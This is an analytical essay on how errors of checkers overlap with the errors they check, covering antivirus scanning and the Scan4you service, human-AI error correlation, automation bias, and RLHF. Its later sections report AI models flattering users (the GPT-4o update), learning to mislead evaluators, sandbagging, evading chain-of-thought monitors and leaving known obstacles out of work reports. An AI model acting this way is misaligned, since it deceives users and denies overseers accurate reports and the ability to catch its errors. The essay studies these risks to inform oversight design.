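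But they had no data on licence fees or false alarms, so "optimal" describes only where the curve flattens. It would flatten even if the engines were independent. If each independent engine caught 60 per cent of malware, two together would catch 84 per cent, three 94, four 97 and five 99. An eighth engine may add little on average but still stop an attacker whose file gets past the other seven.

The collection also probably leaves out the malware that matters most here, the files that every engine and every analyst missed, because people submit a file to MalwareBazaar when they think it is malicious. A study of this kind therefore cannot show how often they all miss the same file.

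### Scan4you

A malware author could use VirusTotal to find out which antivirus engines detect a file before releasing it, but VirusTotal would share the file with the companies the author is trying to evade. A *counter-antivirus service* is a private scanner that gives malware authors the same kind of report without sharing the file with those companies.

One of the largest was Scan4you, which Ruslans Bondars, a resident of Latvia, ran from at least 2009 until 2016. It charged a fee and had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Legitimate scanners tell users that they share data about uploaded files with the antivirus community, but Scan4you promised its users anonymity and said it would not share anything.

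One Scan4you customer used the service while developing Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. Scan4you could also be built into other software, and Citadel's developer integrated it into the Citadel toolkit, so the toolkit included testing against antivirus engines.

In May 2018, a federal jury in Virginia convicted Bondars of two counts of conspiracy and one of computer intrusion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*). In September the judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison. Bondars had argued that the service had legal uses and that he was not responsible for illegal ones. The judge told him there was no chance he had not known about the harm.

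For sentencing, the court put the losses at $20.5 billion. This figure does not measure how much damage antivirus software would have prevented without Scan4you. Some of the malware might have evaded detection anyway, and some victims might not have had antivirus software that would have caught it.

The best-known crime linked to the service shows how hard this is to judge. In 2013, a Scan4you customer stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the retailer Target, which spent roughly $292 million as a result. But according to testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison*, the thief did not use Scan4you to enter Target's system or take the data. A Verizon expert who helped investigate the breach said the thief had probably used the files tested there to find where Target stored payment information.

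The defence also pointed out that the malware had gone through a mainstream scanner, and that Target's own security system had detected the breach but its warning had been ignored. If so, at least one check worked, and the failure came afterwards.

Similar services continued to operate after the case. The Los Angeles Times article noted in 2018 that they were still easy to find, and in May 2025 the authorities seized another, AVCheck.

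### What sharing changes

A malware author who tests a file on VirusTotal finds out which engines detect it, but the antivirus companies also get a copy. A private scanner gives the results only to the author, who can keep testing for as long as time and money allow without alerting those companies.

Sharing doesn't protect everyone immediately. Haq and colleagues had VirusTotal scan their 1,500 recent samples every day for 90 days. On average, about 64 per cent of engines detected a sample on the first day. This rose to almost 69 per cent over the next 30 days and then changed little. A malware author who can do all the damage on the first day may therefore be willing to reveal the file. Sharing does more harm to one who wants to keep using the same malware, or who needs many tests to perfect it.

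### When the malware has already passed the test

None of the detection studies identified which samples malware writers had tested in advance, so their miss rates can't show how well a set of engines would perform against malware already tested against those same engines.

Suppose a malware author tests a file against every engine a company uses and releases it only if they all miss it. If the author's copies of the engines are accurate and up to date, the file will get past all of them on the day of release, whether the company uses two or 20. Using more engines, and more diverse ones, can make such a file harder to produce, but it doesn't reduce the file's chance of getting through once the author has produced it.

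An engine the malware author has not tested can still catch the file, although less often than its average miss rate suggests. Suppose the engines behave like the similar checks in the earlier example, which missed 10 per cent of errors overall, and the author keeps only files that pass three of them. Nearly all these files will be hard ones, so a fourth engine would miss about 55 per cent of them. It would still catch the rest, while the three tested engines would catch none.

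Future updates can help for the same reason. The malware author can test against today's signatures but not against those that antivirus companies will write next week. Bishop and colleagues found that these companies took different lengths of time to detect new malware, even among the hardest tenth of samples. A company with several engines is at risk only until the fastest of them can detect the file.

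### When the copy is imperfect

The version of an engine available for testing may not behave like the one that protects a customer. VirusTotal uses command-line versions and warns that they do not behave exactly like the desktop products. Algaith and colleagues compared the two versions of nine companies' products, using 3,605 samples over 31 days in late 2013. The VirusTotal version missed less than the full product for seven of the nine. Some full products detected a file more than three weeks after the VirusTotal version did. Algaith and colleagues speculate that companies try new signatures on VirusTotal first to avoid false alarms among their customers. But a smaller comparison by Leka and colleagues (2022), cited by Haq and colleagues, found that the desktop products did better.

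For someone testing in private, overall miss rates matter less than whether a file that gets past the copy will also get past the original. The counts that Algaith and colleagues published make it possible to work this out for ordinary malware, with the VirusTotal version as the copy:

| Company | Sample-days that the VirusTotal version missed | Share of these that the full product also missed |
|---|---|---|
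| AntiVir | 425 | 100% |
| McAfee | 2,040 | 100% |
| Microsoft | 2,403 | 100% |
| F-Secure | 1,392 | 99.9% |
| Sophos | 1,803 | 99.7% |
| Kaspersky | 2,114 | 99.3% |
| Symantec | 73 | 40% |
| Comodo | 470 | 13% |
| AVG | 1,877 | 3% |

For six companies, the full product missed almost everything that the VirusTotal version had missed, so the VirusTotal version would have been a reliable guide to what would get past the full product. For AVG, it would have been nearly useless for that purpose. The results might be different for a file that someone had altered until it passed the VirusTotal version, because the alteration might exploit a peculiarity that the full product does not share.

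A human reviewer can't be copied in this way. An adversary can't privately test a thousand variants of the same faulty program on an engineer to learn which ones she would approve at work. She would notice the repetition and could warn her colleagues. She might also catch an error that she had missed the day before, so even with an exact record of her past decisions, an adversary couldn't predict her next one with certainty.

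However, someone could train a model on a reviewer's past decisions to predict new ones, then test any number of variants on it without the reviewer knowing. Developers already train models of human judgement for other purposes, and even an imperfect model could help someone find errors that the reviewer misses.

How often the model agrees with the reviewer would be a poor measure of this danger. The two McAfee versions gave the same verdict on 97.8 per cent of sample-days, and the two AVG versions on 98.3 per cent. Malware that passed the VirusTotal version also passed the full product every time for McAfee, but only 3 per cent of the time for AVG. Most of the agreement came from malware that both versions caught, which is of no use to an attacker. A model of a reviewer could agree with her on nearly every piece of work and still be wrong about which errors she would miss.

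## Degrees of dependence between a system's errors and a reviewer's blind spots

A malware author looks for files that scanners miss, but an AI system's errors can fall in a reviewer's blind spots without any such search. For example, the system may have learned from people who make the same mistakes as the reviewer. How much her review helps depends on how the overlap arises.

### Seven degrees

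Suppose an engineer reviews code that an AI system has written. There are seven ways in which its errors might be related to what she misses:

- *Complementary errors*: the system tends to go wrong where she is strong. It misapplies the company's billing rules, which she knows by heart.
- *Independence*: its errors have nothing to do with her misses. It occasionally types a wrong number, and she occasionally overlooks one because the phone rings.
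- *Shared difficulty*: some problems are hard for both. Neither notices a fault that appears only when two parts of the program run at the same moment.
- *Shared origin*: both learned from the same data or people. A popular but insecure tutorial taught both of them how to store passwords.
- *Influence*: seeing the system's answer changes her judgement. She would have spotted a gap herself, but a confident comment in the code says that the case cannot arise, so she moves on.
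- *Selection*: training has rewarded the system for code that she approved. The errors she catches have become rare, and the errors she misses have not.
- *Concealment*: the system predicts what she will check and puts a fault where she will not look.

Several of these can occur together, and a later one does not always let more errors through than an earlier one. Strong shared difficulty, for example, can let more through than slight influence. The kind of dependence changes along the list. Difficulty and origin are settled before the reviewer opens the file. Influence makes her judgement depend on the system's answer. The errors depend on what she can see only when there is selection or concealment.

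### Telling the degrees apart

In a *blind* review, the reviewer works out her own answer without seeing the system's. Blind reviews and a few other comparisons can separate each degree from the next:

| Question | What to compare | Sign of the later degree |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary errors or independence? | Errors that the system and a blind reviewer both make, against the product rule | As many as predicted, not fewer |
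| Independence or shared difficulty? | The same | More than predicted |
| Shared difficulty or shared origin? | The reviewer, against an equally skilled person who learned from other sources | The reviewer gives the system's wrong answer more often |
| Shared origin or influence? | Review of the same cases with and without sight of the system's answer | She misses more errors when she sees it |
| Influence or selection? | Her miss rates for the system's own errors and for planted errors of equal difficulty, before and after training on her approval | After training she misses more of the system's errors but no more of the planted ones |
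| Selection or concealment? | The system's errors when it has information about different reviewers, with no further training | The errors move to whatever each reviewer tends to miss |

Even the simplest comparison needs a lot of data. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals run it before they adopt a diagnostic AI. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the AI in 60, and both in 15. The product rule predicts about seven joint errors, less than half the actual number, yet the correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.1, which looks harmless. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the prediction. But joint errors are so rare that a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 per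 cent of audits with 20,000.

Using planted errors requires deciding what "equal difficulty" means. If the experimenter matches errors by how often this reviewer misses them, the difference disappears by construction. Other experts, whose approval played no part in the training, have to judge the difficulty. But if training has exploited a blind spot that all experts share, they will rate those errors as hard, and the comparison will show no difference.

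### Where people and AI go wrong together

Several teams have compared people's blind answers with AI answers to the same questions. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 medical cases and five language models of the GPT-4 generation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions of the kind that people who oversee AI have to answer, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) includes a comparison between two specially trained models, working together, and 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. If the errors were independent, people would be wrong equally often whether or not the AI was:

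| Who answered | Wrong on all cases | Wrong on cases the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 49% | 62–70% |
| Five physicians together | 22% | 35–45% |
| Three raters voting on safety questions | 37.5% | 63% |
| Majority of 48 management experts | 58% | 61% |

Physicians count as wrong only if they did not list the correct diagnosis at all. Pooling five physicians removes many individual lapses, and the misses that remain overlap relatively more with the AI's. Zöller and colleagues call the errors complementary because a physician still supplied the right diagnosis in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases an AI missed. In the stricter sense used here, the errors are the opposite of complementary, because physicians did worse than usual on those cases.

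Only the management experts' errors came close to being independent of the AI's. The experts and the AI were both wrong on 20 pitches, and the product rule predicts 19. With 89 pitches, the close match could easily be luck.

Complementary errors seem hard to produce even on purpose. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to correct human errors, argue against the obvious answer or use different information did not reliably change this.

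These overlaps could come from shared difficulty or shared origin. Mammography may be the clearest case of shared difficulty. Amoei and colleagues cite a finding that lesions radiologists struggle to diagnose are also difficult for AI. Zöller and colleagues' results also suggest shared difficulty. When a physician and a language model were both wrong, they usually named different wrong diagnoses, as one would expect if the case was simply hard. When two language models were both wrong, they were much more likely to name the same wrong diagnosis.

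### What language models have in common

When one AI system checks another, a checker that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. For 71 models on one set of questions, the average was 60 per cent, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33. For 349 models on another set, it was 42 per cent, against 13 for random choice. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

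Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models agree often merely by both being right. It has the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions. If they match in this way on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5, halfway from independence to perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities each model gives to the options.

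Goel and colleagues then had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The higher scores were partly deserved, since the models most similar to a capable judge also tend to be more accurate. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41.

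Shared origin may not cause all of this. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on errors when they had the same developer or underlying architecture. But in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models from the same lineage agreed on 42.0 per cent of their joint errors, and models from different lineages agreed on 43.9 per cent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models correlated at about 0.65 by the more robust measures, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike. Buying the checker from another company may therefore help very little.

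One explanation is that developers all train their models on much the same text. Another is that some wrong answers are attractive to everybody. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, often because that option was attractive. Difficulty explains less, as Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Separating the explanations properly would require models trained on different data, which none of these studies had.

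Shared errors limit how much a panel of AI judges can improve on a single judge. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 83 cases in which a cheap judging model was confident and wrong, and gave them to three stronger language models. The median of their verdicts repeated the wrong answer in 82 cases. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which would produce the same result.

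Checkers that work in different ways seem to do better. *Theoria* (2026) compares three methods of checking written reasoning, one that goes step by step and two that judge the whole. At least one method erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. Depending on the pair of methods compared, 14 to 36 per cent of the errors made by either were made by both. This overlap is small, but it is larger than the roughly 3 per cent expected from independent checks that each miss 5 per cent.

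### Whether people overlap with models less

In every study that compared the two, people's errors overlapped less with language models' errors than the models' errors did with each other. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of two leading models correlated at 0.60, while people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and four models could recognise faked legal evidence in 999 images. The models were right and wrong on much the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, while the correlations between people's results and each model's were 0.26 to 0.34.

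A low correlation can also come from lapses. Someone who sometimes clicks the wrong button will correlate weakly with everyone, even people with the same blind spots. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study voted in threes, which removes some lapses, and their correlation with the models was higher than that of the people who judged legal images. The tasks differed too, so this is only a hint that lapses explain part of the gap.

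There is also some evidence that people share blind spots with language models, which learn from human writing. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. Shi and colleagues gave raters a model's three best answers in random order, without showing which it ranked first, so the raters could not defer to its ranking. When the top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on questions about lying and 16 per cent on questions about values. Either the same wrong answers appealed to them or the model's arguments for those answers were more convincing.

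### Seeing the answer first

All these comparisons used people's own answers, but a reviewer normally sees the system's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice and, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, to miss problems that the machine did not flag.

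*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Training in the use of AI may not prevent this. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had received 20 hours of such training.

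Reviewers may be less accurate when a tool's advice is wrong even if the advice did not influence them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it did not. If a tool errs on harder cases, clinicians may do worse on those cases even without seeing its advice. To measure the tool's influence, a study also needs clinicians' answers to the same cases without the advice.

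Shi and colleagues found that on questions the Sonnet model got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7 per cent of the time, and raters who saw its suggested answers were right 20.6 per cent of the time. With a second form of help, based on Google's Gemini, accuracy fell almost as much, from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Accuracy over all questions barely changed, because assisted raters did better where the model was right. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, unaided raters missed 10 per cent and assisted raters missed 15 or 19 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove that the help caused the difference.

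Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts in pathology made 560 assessments with AI advice. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 (7 per cent) and corrected an error of their own in 29. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine had used online workers with nothing at stake. In a randomised trial of a medical chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from notes by other doctors. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison would not reveal whether a doctor had occasionally adopted a wrong conclusion.

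A clinician's view can also influence the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view. But in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time if it had already received them, and 3 per cent if it had not. A hospital that uses such a system to check its doctors may get their own opinions back. Clinicians who asked the AI for a second opinion still raised their average score from 75 to 82 per cent, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A reviewer can therefore become more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's errors.

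### When the system argues for its answer

A modern AI system can also explain and defend its answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

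The volume of the AI's claims seems to explain much of its advantage. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, debaters with extra coaching tied with it. Its accuracy mattered little to the audience. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

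The participants were members of the public discussing politics, not engineers who could run the code, so the experiments do not measure how often reviewers miss errors. They do suggest that a long, fluent justification could persuade a reviewer to approve a wrong answer, especially one the reviewer cannot test. Most of the effect on opinions had worn off after five to ten months, but a reviewer usually decides within minutes. Such a justification is influence if the system believes its wrong answer, and concealment if it knows the answer is wrong.

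### Fewer errors can be harder errors

Two systems that err equally often can differ in how much their errors overlap with a reviewer's blind spots. Amoei and colleagues point out that when two models are both 90 per cent accurate, one may fail exactly where doctors fail while the other catches what doctors miss.

Progress can change both at once. In the earlier example, a reviewer received 9,000 easy errors, of which she missed 5 per cent, and 1,000 hard ones, of which she missed 55 per cent. Suppose a better system makes only a tenth as many easy errors and just as many hard ones:

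| | Errors made | Errors the reviewer misses | Her miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Better system | 1,900 | 595 | 31% |
| Better system with harder work | 2,900 | 1,145 | 39% |

The better system reduces errors by 81 per cent but missed errors by only 40 per cent. In the last row, the company trusts the system with harder work, which adds another 1,000 hard errors. More errors then get past the reviewer than with the original system, although the better system makes fewer than a third as many errors in total.

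Evidence from language models supports this worry. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models have more similar errors, even when they come from different developers, so an AI checker may become less useful as both models improve. There is less evidence about human reviewers. Goel and colleagues cite an early finding that image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. By contrast, the five models tested by Zöller and colleagues missed between 34 and 54 per cent of diagnoses, but the share of each model's misses that a physician could correct varied only from 30 to 38 per cent. None of these studies followed the same reviewers through successive generations of a system.

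A reviewer's miss rate may rise after an AI system is upgraded because the system no longer makes the easy errors. To show that training on her approval selected the remaining errors, researchers would have to find that she misses them more often than planted errors of equal difficulty.

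## Errors selected by training on human approval, and errors concealed deliberately

Developers train most language models partly on people's approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, and people rate them, often by choosing the better of two. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these ratings, because paying people to rate every answer during training would cost too much. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

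### What training on approval leaves behind

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Sixty are correct, 36 contain errors that a human rater catches, and four contain errors that she misses, so she approves 64. If training then makes the model write only the kinds of program she approved, in the same proportions, its error rate falls from 40 per cent to 6.25 per cent (4 in 64).

If the person whose approval trained the model also reviews its work, she will approve all of it. Of the programs she approves, 6.25 per cent are wrong, the same as before training. Her review used to stop nine errors in ten and now stops none, because training has already removed everything she would have caught. A second reviewer could still catch some of the remaining errors, but only if their blind spots differ from hers.

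The example assumes that she missed the four errors because of blind spots. If she had missed them through occasional lapses, she would usually reject the same kinds of error, and over many ratings training would discourage them too.

Selection does more harm on tasks the model can rarely do. If only five programs in 100 are correct and the rater misses the errors in ten others, two thirds of the programs she approves are wrong, so training mostly reinforces work that only looks right.

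Raters may also prefer a wrong answer to a right one. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made the model more agreeable and less truthful. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. In a test set about shopping, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

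Not every study finds more dishonesty after such training. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six publicly available models, some trained on example answers and others on preferences, and measured how often they faked an answer instead of complying with a request or refusing it. The preference-trained models faked answers slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison of so few models could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

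### Optimising against a reward model

The reward model adds its own errors to the raters'. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training exploits the reward model's errors. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and measured how the gold score changed.

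The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. One of their methods, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d measure how far this selection moves the answers away from what the model would ordinarily produce. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gold score, counted from its starting level, closely followed

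R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α determines the early gains and β the losses from selecting too hard. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the same formula with log d in place of d inside the brackets.

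Random noise in the scores would not by itself produce the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise, but the expected true quality still rises with the score. The share of each gain that is real is

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, so the gold score should rise more slowly than expected but never fall. Since it did fall, either the noise had some other form or the reward models were wrong in a way that inflated the scores of the high-scoring answers.

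Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. But according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for how over-optimisation depends on the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use their results to work out how many comparisons are enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

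The gold model in this experiment was right by definition, so the experiment shows training exploiting a reward model's errors, not the errors of the people whose ratings it was trained on. If people can recognise the bad answers that a reward model favours, they can reject them.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training also produces errors that people miss. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether the work came from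 the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
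| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change in the second row as a fall of 1.8 points. For the last two columns, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Reduced effort does not seem to explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests.

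The programming task shows how selection can work without any plan to deceive. In a pilot study, students had checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, which the model had never seen. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests for its problem. Before training, the model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its clear structure made the fault easy to find.

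The trained model's programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correctness, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### How realistic the experiment was

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious faults in its question-answering task, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not determine which answer was correct. The model being trained received only the first part, because the software cut each passage off at about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), while the average length was about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened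 passages, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the text that remained.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original experiment, the trained models chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 per cent of the time. A model that cannot determine the answer can still learn to argue well for a guess. When the researchers provided the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, RLHF raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They no longer found *reward hacking*, which here means that the reward rises while accuracy falls.

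The missing text was not the only cause. When that fault was restored and the newer model and other changes were kept, the model learned little, but reward hacking did not return. The replication covered only one of the three versions of the experiment and none of the human tests, so nobody has shown whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that popular training software often shortens texts. They also said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable for some kinds of work, but their original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the set-up as standard practice.

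The question-answering results are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They show what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can determine the truth, which could also happen with work too difficult for both. The programming result is stronger evidence. The software shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have made the code denser, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, two easy tests are a weaker reward than a careful developer would use.

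Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems through user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday the 27th and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

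A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed review. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

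The automatic evaluations of areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In *A/B tests*, which compare two versions on real users, the few who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no launch test for it.

Some expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The numbers were favourable, however, and OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it. The company later called that the wrong decision and said the testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

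The A/B tests added little protection because they measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. Training favoured answers that users rated highly, and the tests then measured users' ratings, preferences and usage, so if users enjoy flattery, flattering answers do well in both training and testing.

Asking more users which version they prefer doesn't guard against flattery. Suppose each user has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the flattering version, independently of the others. A majority of 101 users will then prefer it about 98 per cent of the time. A larger test measures more accurately what users like, but it doesn't measure whether what they like is good for them. Several such tests therefore provide little more protection against flattery than one, however many people take part.

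The experts could notice something that the other checks missed because they asked a different question. But OpenAI could overrule them, so the update could reach users without their approval. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, considered this the biggest mistake. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

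### Observed and inferred concealment

Researchers have shown that a model can hide its aims by training one to do so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of a model that had been trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it did so. Four teams had investigated the original to test methods for finding hidden objectives. Such models are useful for testing detectors, but they do not show that ordinary training produces concealment. Detectors that work on deliberately trained models may also fail on errors that arise from ordinary training. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that had detected a deliberately planted backdoor almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on errors produced by RLHF.

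OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports tests in which researchers told the model to evade the company's monitors, which read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. It was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating information. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in apparently unrelated text, but Transformer reports that only Astra passed a test that required answering one question while reasoning about something else.

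These tests show what Astra can do on request, but not how often it would do so on its own initiative. They also concern automatic monitors, not human reviewers.

Models have also reportedly concealed information without being asked to. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including invented data, concealed mismatches and attempts to evade oversight. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's later finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A reviewer who relies on such a report may miss a fault that the model had found. The models may be omitting these obstacles deliberately, or training may have reinforced the habit because people prefer reports of success.

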